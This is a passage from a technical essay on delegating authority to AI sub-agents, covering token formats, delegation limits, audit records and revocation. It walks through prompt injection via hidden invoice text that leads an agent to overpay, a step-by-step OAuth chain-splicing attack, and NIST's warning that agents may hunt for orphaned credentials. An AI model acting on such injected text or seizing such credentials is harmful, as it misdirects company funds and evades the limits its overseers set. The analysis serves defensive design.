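Biscuit, a newer token format, replaces the shared key with pairs of private and public keys. A private key signs data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one. The issuer keeps its private key secret and gives every service the public one.

A Biscuit is a series of signed blocks. The parent starts with one block from the issuer and adds another for the payer:

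```text
Parent's token
  block 0: the parent's permissions, public key P1   (signature by the issuer)
  attached: private key S1

Payer's token
  block 0: unchanged
  block 1: the payer's restrictions, public key P2   (signature by S1)
  attached: private key S2
```

To make the payer's token, the parent generates a new key pair, P2 and S2. It writes the restrictions and P2 into block 1 and signs the block with S1. It then replaces S1 with S2 in the payer's copy.

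The payment service uses the issuer's public key to check block 0. That block contains P1, which the service uses to check block 1. Finally, it checks that the attached key, S2, matches P2. An attacker who deleted block 1 would need S1 to make the remaining token valid, and the payer's copy doesn't contain it.

The restrictions are rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. For the payer they could look like this:

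```text
check if operation("pay"), invoice("1041"), amount($a), $a <= 1200;
check if time($t), $t < 2026-10-07T14:05:00Z;
```

A holder can add statements as well as restrictions to a new block. A hijacked payer might add a statement that a manager had approved a larger payment. By default, the payment service ignores such statements when it evaluates the rules of earlier blocks, so the payer can't use them to satisfy conditions set by the issuer or by the payer's parent.

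As with macaroons, the service checks the request against all the restrictions and doesn't have to compare scopes.

### PEDIGREE and the Agent Identity Protocol

In Rampalli's PEDIGREE proposal, a parent can also create its sub-agent's token by itself, but it writes a new token instead of adding to its own. The parent first checks that its own token is still valid. It then chooses a subset of its permissions, writes a policy no wider than its own, and adds its token's identifier to a list of ancestors. Finally, it signs the new token with its private key.

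| Field | Parent | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | `invoice-agent` | `invoice-payer` |
| Ancestors' tokens | None | The parent's token |
| Number of delegations | 0 | 1 |
| Policy | Pay cost centre A's invoices, up to $5,000 each | Pay invoice 1041, up to $1,200 |
| Expiry | 14:15 | 14:05 |

A hijacked parent can still write $50,000 into the payer's policy and sign it, so the payment service has to catch the change. Rampalli requires the service to retrieve every ancestor's token, check each signature, and compare each agent's scopes and policy with those of the agent before it. The parent can therefore work offline, but the payment service can't unless the payer supplies its ancestors' tokens. A Biscuit, by contrast, can't express a limit higher than its parent's.

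One step of the verification procedure is also wrong. It has the verifier compare entries in the list of ancestors with the ancestors' agent names, but the list holds token identifiers. A verifier that followed this step literally would reject valid tokens. The mistake would be easy to correct, but developers can't yet build compatible software from the proposal's text alone.

For sub-agents that live less than five minutes, Rampalli recommends using the agent's public key as its name. The payer could then start work without an entry in any registry. But an investigator would find a long string of characters in the log instead of `invoice-payer` and have to use the list of ancestors to connect it to the invoice agent.

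A rival proposal, the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), calls its credentials invocation-bound capability tokens. According to Rampalli, AIP uses Biscuit to narrow these tokens, gives sub-agents their own key-based names and requires each delegation to include some context for auditors. He claims that Biscuit's design allows a "parent swap", in which an attacker replaces a token's parent with one from another chain that has the same scope.

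That objection looks weak. A Biscuit verifier checks every block, starting from the issuer's, and each block's signature depends on a key named in the block before it. To move the payer's block into another parent's token, an attacker would need a private key from that token. The attack would work only if AIP's verifiers checked less than Biscuit requires.

PEDIGREE and AIP are individual drafts, so neither is an adopted standard. Rampalli published the first version of PEDIGREE in April 2026, and it expires on 27 October 2026. He lists one implementation, written in Go. He dates the version of AIP he criticises to March 2026.

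### Looking up permissions at each request

The payer's credential doesn't have to contain any permissions. A central authorization service can store who has delegated what to whom, and the payment service can ask it about each request. For the payer, this would work as follows:

1. The parent asks the authorization service to record that the payer may pay invoice 1041, up to $1,200, until 14:05. The service authenticates the parent and refuses if the parent may not delegate.
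2. The payer receives a short-lived certificate that proves its name.
3. The payer sends its payment request with the certificate. The payment service checks the certificate and asks whether this payer may make this payment.
4. The authorization service follows the records from the payer to the parent and from the parent to Ana. It allows the payment only if every step permits it.

The payer's certificate is the same before and after the delegation. Only the records change:

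```text
Before
  ana -> invoice-agent            pay, cost centre A, up to $5,000, until 14:15

After
  ana -> invoice-agent            pay, cost centre A, up to $5,000, until 14:15
  invoice-agent -> invoice-payer  pay, invoice 1041, up to $1,200, until 14:05
```

Ibrahim and Li's graph of delegations works this way, so cutting Ana's access at 14:04 would stop the payer at its next request. A payer with a signed token could keep paying until 14:05 unless the payment service learned of the change some other way.

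AAuth's simplest mode similarly uses a credential without permissions. In the August version, Hardt describes an agent that signs a request with only its identity, and the service then applies its own access rules. A service can do this with a fixed list of agents, but to support sub-agents that exist for two minutes, it also needs up-to-date records of who started them and for what purpose.

An agent's name isn't always enough to find the right record. Suppose the company runs one permanent payer that serves Ana's run and the finance director's at the same time. If the authorization service combined what both had delegated to the payer, hidden text in one of Ana's invoices could trigger a payment that only the director had authorized. So each request needs to identify its run, and the host program, not the model, should add the identifier.

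The authorization service also has to be fast and available. If it goes down, the payment service must either refuse payments or approve them without checking. The payment service could store recent results to reduce the load, but it might then allow a payment shortly after someone has withdrawn permission.

### Speed, connections and keys

Suppose the parent starts three payers and each makes ten payments. With token exchange, the company's software contacts the issuer three times, and the payment service can check all 30 requests with the issuer's public key. With macaroons or Biscuits, the company's software makes no extra calls. With a central authorization service, it makes three calls to record the delegations and another 30 to check the payments. At the median speed that Ibrahim and Li measured, the 30 checks would take about a fifth of a second. That delay hardly matters for payments,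 but checking every request could matter for an agent that reads thousands of small files.

| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit | Central lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the parent create a payer's access offline? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the payment service check a request offline? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| What does the service need for the check? | The issuer's public key | The shared secret key | The issuer's public key | A connection to the authorization service |
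| What could an attacker steal to create new authority? | The issuer's private key | The shared key, from the issuer or the service | The issuer's private key | Permission to change the records |
| When does a cut in Ana's permissions reach the payer? | When its token expires | When its token expires | When its token expires | At its next request |

The table assumes that the payment service relies only on tokens in the cases that use them. The service could also check a list of cancelled tokens before each payment, but it would then need a connection to that list.

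Someone who steals the payer's Biscuit can use its attached private key, S2, only to add restrictions. The thief can also use the token itself, unless one of its restrictions requires proof of the payer's identity. Agents' keys in PEDIGREE are more dangerous, because a parent's key can sign a child token with any contents, and only the verifier's comparisons limit what that token permits.

### When an attacker controls the parent

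Suppose that at 14:04 an attacker takes over the program that hosts the parent. Unless someone intervenes, the attacker can use the parent's own authority until 14:15 to pay cost centre A's invoices, up to $5,000 each. None of these methods prevents that, because narrowing the payer's credential limits only the damage from a hijacked payer.

With token exchange, the attacker can then request more sub-agent tokens, but the issuer has a record of each request and can limit how many tokens it issues or stop issuing them. If the issuer enforces the parent's expiry time, the new tokens also expire by 14:15. If it instead issues one-hour tokens, as in the standard's example, the attacker can obtain one at 14:14 and keep making payments until 15:14.

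With a macaroon or a Biscuit, the attacker can create thousands of tokens and send them to other machines, and nobody will know until one of them makes a request. Each token still has the parent's limits and expires by 14:15, because the attacker can't remove either restriction. But each also allows payments of up to $5,000, so the company needs a shared counter at the payment service to limit the total.

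With a central authorization service, the attacker can record new delegations, but the company can see them. Once an administrator deletes the parent's own record, the parent and every sub-agent under it lose access at their next request. However, the company depends heavily on the service, because an attacker who could change its records freely could give any agent any permission.

An attacker may only need to take over the parent's model, which is easier than taking over the host program. Hidden text in an invoice could cause the model to start a payer with a limit of $4,900 instead of $1,200. The delegation would pass a check against the parent's authority under every method, because $4,900 is within the parent's limit.

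An issuer or an authorization service can catch this by applying another rule, such as a maximum equal to the amount in the purchase order. When the parent narrows its own token, nobody else takes part, so the payment service has to apply that rule later. The operator's ceiling in PEDIGREE wouldn't be enough because it is the same for all agents, and a ceiling high enough for the company's ordinary $5,000 payments would also allow this one.

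Token exchange with a strict issuer probably suits the invoice company best. Its agents start only a few payers, they can always reach the issuer, and the company can check the amount against the purchase order each time an agent requests a token. Biscuits make more sense for reader sub-agents that the parent starts by the hundred, or that run where they can't reach the issuer. The company can also combine the methods by letting the parent narrow a 15-minute Biscuit for its readers and having the payment service look up current permissions before it sends money.

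## Whether delegation can or should be forbidden

At 14:03 the payer received a token for paying invoice 1041. Suppose its model then starts a helper to compare the bank details on the scanned invoice with the supplier's record. Nobody at the company approved this helper, and the company may want to stop the payer from giving it any authority. Calling the payer's credential non-delegatable could mean any of these things:

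| What the company forbids | Can software enforce it? | What the payer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Another program using a copy of the payer's token | Yes, by binding the token to a key | Share the key, or relay the helper's requests |
| The payer creating new credentials from its token | Yes, if every service rejects them | Share the key, or relay the helper's requests |
| The payer acting because another program asked it to | No, if the payer receives messages from other programs | Follow the helper's requests |

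### Binding a token to a key

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, describe one way to bind a token to a private key. For the payer it could work like this:

1. The payer's program generates a key pair and uses the private key to sign a proof, a short message with the public key attached. The host program sends this proof to the issuer with its token request.
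2. The issuer puts a hash of the public key into the payer's token.
3. For each payment request, the payer's program signs a new proof and sends it with the token.
4. The payment service checks the signature, compares the public key with the hash in the token, and compares the proof's contents with the request.

The contents of a proof for the payment request would look roughly like this:

```json
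{
  "jti": "(a random identifier)",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.example.com/pay",
  "iat": 1791381810,
  "ath": "(a hash of the payer's token)"
}
```

The `htm` and `htu` fields hold the request's method and address, so the proof fails at any other service. The `iat` field holds the time of signing, here 14:03:30, and the service accepts the proof only for a short time afterwards. It can also store the `jti` identifier and refuse a second request that uses it.

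The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the invoice number and the amount. Someone who intercepted the token and an unused proof could attach them to a different payment request, though the token would still limit that payment to invoice 1041 and $1,200. Fett and colleagues rely on the encrypted connection to prevent this kind of tampering.

*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley and colleagues) binds the token to a certificate instead. When a program connects to the issuer, it presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer puts a hash of the certificate into the token. The payment service checks that hash against the certificate the payer presents when it connects, and must reject the token if they don't match.

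Binding tokens to certificates suits agents that already have certificates, but it complicates requests made on another party's behalf. If the host program requested the payer's token over its own connection, the issuer would normally bind the token to the host's certificate, and the payer couldn't use it. With DPoP, the payer can sign the proof and the host can send the request.

Google Cloud's hosted agents use certificates for direct calls to Google Cloud services and DPoP for calls that go beyond its gateway. Neither method separates sub-agents that share one hosted instance.

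Binding protects a token against outsiders much better than against its holder. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs on a bank computer, dates them in the future, and copies them to another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. The service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value that the service supplied. Even without that value, proofs signed in advance for the payer's token would stop working when the token expired at 14:05.

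A payer could also give the helper its private key. Special hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but the payer could still sign proofs for the helper or send the helper's requests as its own. An attacker who runs code inside the payer's program can do the same while the program is online.

### Flags and counters

The company may also want to stop the payer from making a new token for its helper. A program with a private key can sign anything, so such a ban works only if services reject the new token.

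*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) describes certificates that grant permissions directly to public keys. Each certificate has a yes-or-no field that determines whether the holder may only use the permission or may also delegate all or part of it by signing a certificate for another key.

Ellison's example is a firewall in front of US Defense Department computers. The firewall stores a single entry, which allows the Secretary of Defense's key to delegate all access. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign certificates for theirs, until an enlisted man receives permission to use one protocol but not to delegate it. This lets the department control access without storing a huge list of people in the firewall.

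The SPKI working group had planned to use a number instead of a yes-or-no field, so that a grantor could allow, for example, two further delegations. It dropped the idea because nobody could reliably predict the right number. For instance, a user might need one more step just to give a laptop a temporary key. A depth limit also doesn't restrict how many sub-agents each agent may start. Two levels allow 110 sub-agents if every agent may start 10, and 10,100 if every agent may start 100.

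*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) Proxy Certificate Profile* (2004) defines proxy certificates, which let a program act for a user. Tuecke, Welch and colleagues designed them for grid computing, in which organisations pool their machines for large jobs. Each certificate can limit how many further proxy certificates may follow it in a chain. A limit of zero allows none, and omitting the limit allows any number.

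In their main example, an engineer called Steve asks a file transfer service to move large files between machines while he is offline. The service must pass some of his authority to the storage machines so that they can authenticate each other:

```text
Steve
  -> transfer service       limit 1
       -> storage machine   limit 0
            -> any further certificate: rejected
```

If Steve set the transfer service's limit to zero, the storage machines couldn't get their certificates, so he has to know something about how the service works internally to choose the right number. But the limit is useful when an attacker takes over a job, because the attacker can't use a certificate with a limit of zero to delegate authority to more jobs elsewhere. A service can also set its own stricter rule. According to Tuecke and colleagues, a highly secure service might refuse proxy certificates altogether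 or accept only one level.

They also found a weakness in bans on delegation that depend on names. Suppose an administrator grants an extra permission to one proxy certificate by name and forbids its holder to pass the permission on. Whoever issued that certificate could issue another with the same name to a different program, which could then use the permission. Tying the permission to a public key would prevent this.

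Kerberos, an older login system for organisations' networks, uses a central server to control delegation. Its credentials are called tickets, and a user's program can obtain a copy for another machine only if the ticket has a "forwardable" flag. Tuecke and colleagues point out that the server takes part in every delegation, whereas the holder of a proxy certificate can delegate alone. The Kerberos server can therefore refuse to issue a forbidden ticket, while a forbidden proxy certificate can be created and is rejected only when somebody tries to use it.

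No flag can stop a macaroon's holder from adding restrictions to it, but the payer's macaroon already contains `caller = invoice-payer`. If the payer added `caller = bank-checker` for its helper, nobody could use the resulting macaroon, because the sender would have to be both agents.

For current agents, the Coalition for Secure AI suggests enforcing a maximum delegation depth through short token lifetimes, restricted audiences and constrained token exchange. Only token exchange can limit depth directly, because the issuer can count the nested `act` fields in a token and refuse to add another. A two-minute lifetime and a single audience limit what a chain can do, but software could still start ten levels of sub-agents in two minutes.

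| Design | Control on delegation | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| SPKI certificates | A yes-or-no field | The service that checks the chain |
| Proxy certificates | A maximum number of further certificates | The service that checks the chain |
| Kerberos | A flag on the ticket | The central server |
| Token exchange with a depth limit | A maximum number of actors | The issuer |

### Acting at another agent's request

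None of these controls stops the payer from doing what its helper tells it to do. Suppose the payer's model decides by itself to pay $1,200 for invoice 1041 on one run, and makes the same payment on another run because the helper told it to. Both times, the payment service receives a valid token, a valid proof from the payer's key and the same payment details, so it has no basis for allowing one payment and refusing the other.

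The host program has more information, because it can read the messages between the two agents. It could block any message that looks like an instruction, but the helper can influence the payer without giving one. The payer sends the money only if the helper reports that the bank details match. To remove this influence, the company would have to make the payer ignore the helper's answers, and then there would be no reason to have a helper.

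An agent that can't share its token can still send another agent the data it reads. The Coalition for Secure AI lists this as a threat, noting that agents can pass data or relay calls to do together what neither could do alone. For example, an agent that can read invoices but can't access the internet could send them to an agent that has internet access but no permission to read invoices.

The company can still limit what other agents can do through the payer. The host can let the payer connect only to the services and agents it needs. It can also require the helper to answer only "match" or "no match", so that hidden text in an invoice can't pass through the helper into the payer's context. A hijacked helper could then cause a wrong decision about invoice 1041, but it couldn't propose a different invoice or amount. To protect sensitive data, the Coalition suggests flagging an agent that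 has handled it as "tainted" and keeping that agent away from outside services until the flag is removed.

### Karp's argument against blocking delegation

If a determined holder can get around a ban, the ban may do more harm than good. Karp, in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, makes this case in a guest post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. He has worked for decades on capability security, the approach Hardy recommended for the compiler at Tymshare. His argument goes roughly like this:

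1. People and programs need help with their tasks, and whoever grants a permission can't foresee what help the holder will need.
2. A holder that may not delegate will lend out its own credential or relay requests for its helper.
3. A lent credential gives the helper everything the holder may do, and leaves no way to tell their actions apart.
4. Blocking delegation therefore often makes a system less secure than letting holders pass on part of their authority.

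Karp illustrates how hard it is to foresee what help will be needed by imagining a limit of three delegations that covers every existing use. A business partner then adds a step in which another system countersigns each request, so the chain needs a fourth delegation. A fixed list of permitted recipients also fails when the partner reorganises. Steve's file transfer has the same problem, since he must know that the service delegates to storage machines.

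The point is weaker inside the invoice company because the company runs the parent, the payer and the issuer, so its developers can find out about a new step before they deploy it. They may still overlook one, particularly when a model selects at run time which helpers to start.

Karp's other main example is a database. Someone who has permission to query and update it, but has reached the maximum delegation depth, wants to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. The limit stops them from giving the program permission only to query, so they may be tempted to hand over their own credential, which would also let the program change the data in their name.

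This objection is at least as old as SPKI. Some members of its working group opposed any control on delegation because holders could lend their keys or sign requests for others. Ellison grants that the argument has "logical appeal". The group still chose a yes-or-no field for delegation, assuming that users would value their keys too much to lend them or that hardware would prevent copying. It accepted that hardware couldn't stop a holder from signing for others, though a machine without a network connection might make that harder.

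NIST reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work logins, which makes the assumption about users look optimistic. But these logins are easy to copy, so this is weak evidence about keys locked in hardware.

An agent differs from Karp's database user because its model can't lend out credentials that the host program keeps from it. But a developer in a hurry could configure the host to give both agents the same token. NIST also warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorization may look for orphaned credentials or exploit other weaknesses to gain more access.

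Relaying a helper's requests does less damage than lending it the payer's token, because the helper never holds the token and ordinary software in the payer's program can check each request before sending it. But if the model alone decides what to relay, the helper may be able to use all the payer's authority. In either case, the request appears in the service's log as the payer's.

If an attacker who hijacks the payer has to relay every request through it, the company can also stop further requests by shutting the payer down. If the payer could instead create tokens for other machines, the attacker could keep using those tokens after the shutdown, until they expired or the company blocked them. A ban on delegation may therefore be worth having even if a holder can evade it.

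Karp's claims about workarounds come from years of consulting, not measurements, so they show how a ban on delegation can backfire but not how often it does.

He proposes replacing the ban with a request, such as "Please do not delegate", or a policy on when to delegate. A holder who needs to break the policy can give a reason. The company can then review these exceptions and improve the policy.

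Letting someone break a policy if they record a reason for later review seems reasonable for employees, who usually want to keep their jobs. It is much less reassuring for an agent. Hidden text in an invoice could lead a model to break the policy and write a plausible reason, and the money would be gone before anyone read the log. For an agent that reads low-risk files, reviewing exceptions afterwards may be enough.

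### When it matters who holds the authority

Some permissions depend on who holds them. Ellison imagines the US Commerce Department letting certain manufacturers declare a piece of cryptographic software exportable. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer first. If a manufacturer could delegate this authority to a supplier, the supplier would have it without an agreement. Limiting the delegated authority to one product wouldn't solve the problem, because the supplier shouldn't have any of it.

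Read permissions can pose the same problem. Suppose the reading agent gives an outside company's agent access to a single invoice. The grant satisfies the rule that a sub-agent may not have more permissions than its parent, but a supplier's bank details have now left the company. Attenuation limits the recipient's permissions but doesn't establish whether the recipient can be trusted with them.

A manager's right to approve payments is another example. The company gave her that right because it wants her judgement, so letting an agent inherit it would defeat the purpose. A technical ban on delegation can't make her read the invoices, and she might approve everything her assistant recommends, but it keeps the approval under her name, so she has to answer for it. NIST notes that some sectors need a record strong enough that a person can't later deny an action, and mentions financial transactions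 and the sharing of health information.

Long or wide delegation chains are another reason to set limits, even when each agent has less authority than its parent. Each extra credential can be stolen, and each new recipient adds software that the company may not have checked. Karp's database user chooses a helper with some care, but a hijacked payer would choose helpers that benefit the attacker.

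Karp's policy could list approved recipients, but he wouldn't block a holder who had a reason to ignore the policy. For the Commerce Department, that exception would defeat the purpose of the agreement. They therefore disagree mainly about whether somebody must approve an exception before it takes effect.

### A separate credential for an approved helper

The company can forbid the payer from sharing its token or creating new ones, but still let it request a separate token for an approved helper. The issuer would create that token through the same exchange that produced the payer's token.

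Suppose the payer also has a token for reading invoice 1041, valid until 14:05. The issuer's policy might say:

```yaml
agent: invoice-payer
may_start: [bank-checker]
helper_permissions: read the invoice being paid
helper_may_start: []
maximum_helpers_per_run: 1
```

The process would then be:

1. The host program starts the bank checker, which generates its own key pair.
2. The host sends the issuer the payer's reading token, the checker's identity token, a proof signed with the checker's key, and a request for permission to read invoice 1041.
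3. The issuer authenticates the host and applies the policy. It also checks that the payer's reading token covers the request.
4. The issuer signs a token that works only with the checker's key and expires at 14:05.
5. The checker reads the invoice, compares its bank details with the ones the host has supplied from the supplier's record, and answers "match" or "no match".

The two agents never exchange private keys. Tuecke and colleagues use the same precaution for proxy certificates, where the recipient generates the keys and sends the delegating party only a certificate request.

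The result depends on what the payer tries to do:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| The payer gives the checker its payment token | The payment service rejects the token, because the checker can't sign with the payer's key |
| The payer signs a new token for the checker | The document store rejects it, because the issuer didn't sign it |
| The payer requests payment rights for the checker | The issuer refuses, because the policy allows only reading |
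| The payer starts an unapproved helper | The issuer refuses to give that helper a token |
| The payer relays a helper's payment request | The payment service may accept it, within the limits of the payer's token |
| The checker wrongly answers "match" | The payer may send the money |

The problem of acting at another's request remains only in the last two cases. The payment service can limit the damage by taking the account number from the supplier's record instead of the invoice. An attacker then couldn't divert the money to another account by changing the scan, though a dishonest supplier could still get invoice 1041 paid.

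This design also handles Karp's database example, since the user could request a token that only permits queries and give it to the program they doubt. But approval has to be quick, because a user who waits a week for an administrator to approve the program will be tempted to lend out a credential again. NIST similarly says of consumers' agents that the secure path has to be easy, or people will keep sharing their logins.

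The company can speed up requests by approving types of helper in advance. It can also review refusals, as Karp suggests for exceptions. If payers keep requesting a helper that translates foreign invoices, the company should consider adding one to the policy. Until then, a run that needs the translator will stop or go to a person, which is a drawback of blocking first and reviewing later.

A depth limit is easier to change here than in a proxy certificate because it is part of the issuer's policy, not part of a credential already in use. An administrator can allow a fourth level for one type of run without replacing the credentials above it. The limit blocks useful and harmful helpers alike, so it works best as a backup to the list of approved helpers and the limit on their number.

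Karp's objection is harder to answer when the helper belongs to another business. Suppose the payer uses an outside service to verify bank accounts, and that service has sub-agents. The invoice company can't list them all, and the service may not want to disclose them or ask permission whenever it adds one. The company can give the service one token that is bound to the service's key and only permits checking invoice 1041. The service's own software uses the token and gives its sub-agents only the data they need.

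The token can't prevent the outside service from, in effect, relaying its sub-agents' work. A contract can require the service to vet those agents, keep the invoice data private and take responsibility for what they do. If the company needs to approve every agent that handles an invoice, it has to choose a service that will accept that condition or do the check itself.

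## Tracing and revoking authority across a chain of agents

At 14:04 the payer sends $1,200 for invoice 1041. The next morning the warehouse reports that the goods never arrived. An investigator has to find out which agent paid, for whom, under which grant, and who set the limits of that grant. The company may also want to withdraw authority from the agents involved, including any sub-agents they started. Both tasks require a record of who passed authority to whom.

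### The record behind a payment

The Coalition for Secure AI expects organisations to be able to reconstruct which agents existed, what they could do, which delegations they held and what actions they took. For invoice 1041, the records might look like this:

| | User | Parent | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | `ana@example.com` | `invoice-agent`, version 2.3.0 | `invoice-payer` |
| Grant | g-1 | g-2, from g-1 | g-3, from g-2 |
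| May pay | Cost centre A, up to $10,000 | Cost centre A, up to $5,000 an invoice | Invoice 1041, up to $1,200 |
| Who set the limit | An administrator | The issuer, under its policy for payment runs | The parent proposed it and the issuer approved it |
| Valid | Until an administrator changes it | 14:00 to 14:15 | 14:03 to 14:05 |
| Action | Started run-82c1 | Started the payer | Paid $1,200 at 14:04 |

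The payment service's log entry contains the grant number g-3, which the investigator can use to trace the grants back to Ana and see that the payment was within every limit. If the payer's limit had been $4,900, the fourth row would help show whether the parent had asked for too much, the issuer's policy had been too loose, or both.

The investigator needs the invoice, the purchase order and the messages between the agents to find out why the parent agent decided to pay for goods that never arrived, because the grants don't record the reason.

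Gaps in the log would also defeat the investigation. In Muruaga's design, an action can't go ahead unless software outside the model produces evidence of it. The drawback is that a fault in the logging system stops payments too.

### What nested `act` fields record

Suppose the payer has the issuer's approval to start a bank checker. The checker's token would contain this chain:

```json
"sub": "ana@example.com",
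"act": {
  "sub": "bank-checker",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-payer",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

Authority passed from Ana to the invoice agent, which is named in the innermost field, then to the payer, and finally to the checker. Jones and colleagues restrict these fields to information that identifies the actors, which excludes expiry times and audiences. The token therefore doesn't show that the parent could spend $5,000 or that its authority ended at 14:15. The investigator has to get those details from the issuer's log.

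The names can also mislead. Another company may have an agent called `bank-checker`, so an actor's entry may need to include its issuer. An agent that exchanges its own token, perhaps to use it at a different service, can appear twice in a row. An issuer that limits chain length by counting `act` fields would then count that agent twice.

Suppose an administrator blocks `invoice-agent` at 14:03:30, and the payer then presents a token that lists `invoice-agent` as an earlier actor. The standard excludes earlier actors from access decisions, so the payment service is not allowed to refuse the payment because `invoice-agent` is blocked. It needs another reason, such as a notice from the issuer that the payer's own token is no longer valid.

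Muruaga distinguishes recording a delegation chain from attenuating it, which means narrowing the authority passed along at each step. An issuer could sign a token that lists the correct three agents but sets a limit of $50,000, and the recorded chain would look the same.

Two drafts from 2026 would give the history a more definite role. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026) defines when a service that follows its rules may treat the nested actors as authoritative. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) proposes a separate `delegation_chain` field for structured delegation records, which it distinguishes from what `act` expresses at run time.

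### One issuer's signature or one for each hop

In ordinary token exchange, the issuer signs the whole token, including the delegation history. The signature proves that the issuer asserted this chain, but an investigator has to trust the issuer's claim that the parent delegated to the payer. Someone who stole the issuer's key could invent any history.

The agents could instead sign each hop themselves:

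```text
Ana's login service   "invoice-agent may act for Ana on run-82c1"
invoice-agent         "invoice-payer may pay invoice 1041"  + hash of the line above
invoice-payer         "I accept"                            + hash of the line above
```

Each hash ties a statement to the one before it, so nobody can move the payer's acceptance into another chain. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) also requires both sides to sign. The organisation that runs the parent signs the delegation, and the organisation that runs the sub-agent signs a list of all the delegations the sub-agent has accepted.

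*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard that covers both approaches. It distinguishes "declared" chains from "verified" ones, and either kind can disclose the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor.

A signature proves that someone used a key, but it doesn't prove that the agent's owner intended the delegation. If an attacker controlled the parent's host program at 14:03, the parent's signature would still be genuine. Signed hops also make tokens larger, and the company has to keep sub-agents' public keys for as long as it keeps the records, even if the sub-agents existed for only two minutes. The invoice company runs its own issuer, so a log that nobody can rewrite without detection is probably enough. Signed hops are more useful between organisations that don't want to rely on each other's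 issuers.

### Chain splicing

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, which reached the IETF's OAuth working group in February 2026, describes a way to obtain a validly signed token with a false delegation history. The standard requires the issuer to validate the subject token and the actor token, but not to check that they belong to the same delegation.

Suppose the company has another agent, `treasury-payer`, which works for the finance director and is the only agent that may pay accounts abroad. An attacker controls the host program in Ana's run and has found the treasury agent's identity token in a log. The attack would go like this:

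1. The attacker sends the issuer the parent's token from Ana's run as the subject token.
2. As the actor token, the attacker sends the treasury agent's identity token.
3. The issuer checks each token separately and finds both valid.
4. The issuer signs a new token in which `treasury-payer` acts for Ana, with `invoice-agent` as the earlier actor.

The treasury agent never worked for Ana. If the issuer enforces attenuation, the attacker still can't spend more than the parent could. But the log will attribute the attacker's actions to the treasury agent, and the payment service will allow a payment abroad because that agent is permitted to make one.

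Although earlier actors are only informational under the standard, *Delegation Chain Splicing* argues that auditors rely on them anyway, and that some companies use them to check whether a person was involved. Their informational status is no defence of the standard in the treasury example, because the false entry there is the current actor, which the standard tells services to consider.

The analysis rates the weakness as critical where chains affect authorization or audits. It is based on a reading of the standard, with help from Claude and Gemini, and reports no test against a working issuer. An issuer that already checks which sub-agents a parent may start would refuse the treasury agent, so the danger comes from issuers that implement only what the standard requires.

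The proposed fixes work at different points:

| Fix | What it does to the attack | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A `may_act` list in the subject token | The issuer refuses, because the treasury agent isn't on the list | The list doesn't show where an actor's token came from |
| A rule that the subject token's audience must match the actor | The issuer refuses a token meant for `invoice-payer` | The attacker may ask the issuer for a token with a different audience |
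| A central record of delegations | A service finds no delegation from Ana's run to the treasury agent | The service needs access to a complete record |
| A signed receipt for each hop | A service or investigator can check each step | Someone has to issue, carry and check the receipts |

The audience rule has practical difficulties. The parent's token for paying invoices has the payment service as its audience, so the company would need a second token, only for exchange, with the payer as its audience. An exact match also fails if the token contains the name of a service and the actor's token contains the name of one running copy of that service.

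A `may_act` list is hard to write at the start of a run because the parent may not yet have chosen its sub-agents. The issuer can instead check each new sub-agent against its policy when the parent requests a token. At the invoice company, it could also require both tokens to contain the same run identifier. Ana's token would contain `run-82c1` and the treasury agent's would contain the identifier of the director's run, so the exchange would fail. If the issuer also required a proof signed with the treasury agent's key, a token copied from a log would be useless, though a hijacked treasury agent could still sign the proof.

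### Stopping the parent and its sub-agents

The Coalition recommends cascade revocation, in which a company that revokes a delegation also invalidates every delegation that came from it. Token exchange doesn't tie the payer's token to the parent's, and Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation to pass revocations on.

The issuer therefore has to store the link between g-2 and g-3 when it creates the payer's token. If an administrator stops the parent at 14:03:30, the cascade could work like this:

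1. The issuer marks g-2 as revoked and refuses any new request based on it.
2. It finds g-3 and any grants that came from g-3, and revokes them too.
3. It sends the identifiers of the cancelled tokens to every service that might receive them.
4. The host program stops the parent and the payer, and removes their tokens.

A service that checks tokens offline won't detect the change until it receives the third message. Until then, it will accept the payer's token for up to 90 seconds and the parent's for more than 11 minutes. The delay grows if the service also accepts recently expired tokens to allow for differences between clocks. *Delegation Without Escalation* (Hasbini, 2026) describes a five-minute grace period as common in companies' OAuth systems. A grace period that long would let the payer continue until 14:10.

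Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the exposure as a number of operations:

```text
operations after revocation = rate × (lifetime + delivery delay)
```

Suppose a reader opens ten invoices a second. The document store caches its list of cancelled tokens for 30 seconds, and a revocation notice takes five seconds to arrive. The reader could open 10 × 35 = 350 invoices after the revocation. A service that makes payments may be worth setting up to check with the issuer before each payment.

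Revocation notices shouldn't travel from agent to agent down the chain, because an attacker who controlled the parent could withhold them from the payer's services. Hasbini recommends short lifetimes plus a revocation channel outside the chain. He also proposes a useful test that revokes authority at the top while one intermediate agent is offline and measures how long each service below takes to respond.

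### Sub-agents that outlive the user's consent

Suppose Ana withdraws her consent at 14:04. The parent stops, but the payer gets no signal to stop. The payer is now an orphaned sub-agent, still working on a task Ana no longer consents to.

Revoking the payer's token doesn't end its process. The payer can keep using data it has already read, and it may have other credentials. The host program therefore has to keep a list of the sub-agents in each run and stop them all. It could also require each sub-agent to check every few seconds that its run is still active, and shut it down if the check fails. That would handle cases where a parent crashes without sending a message.

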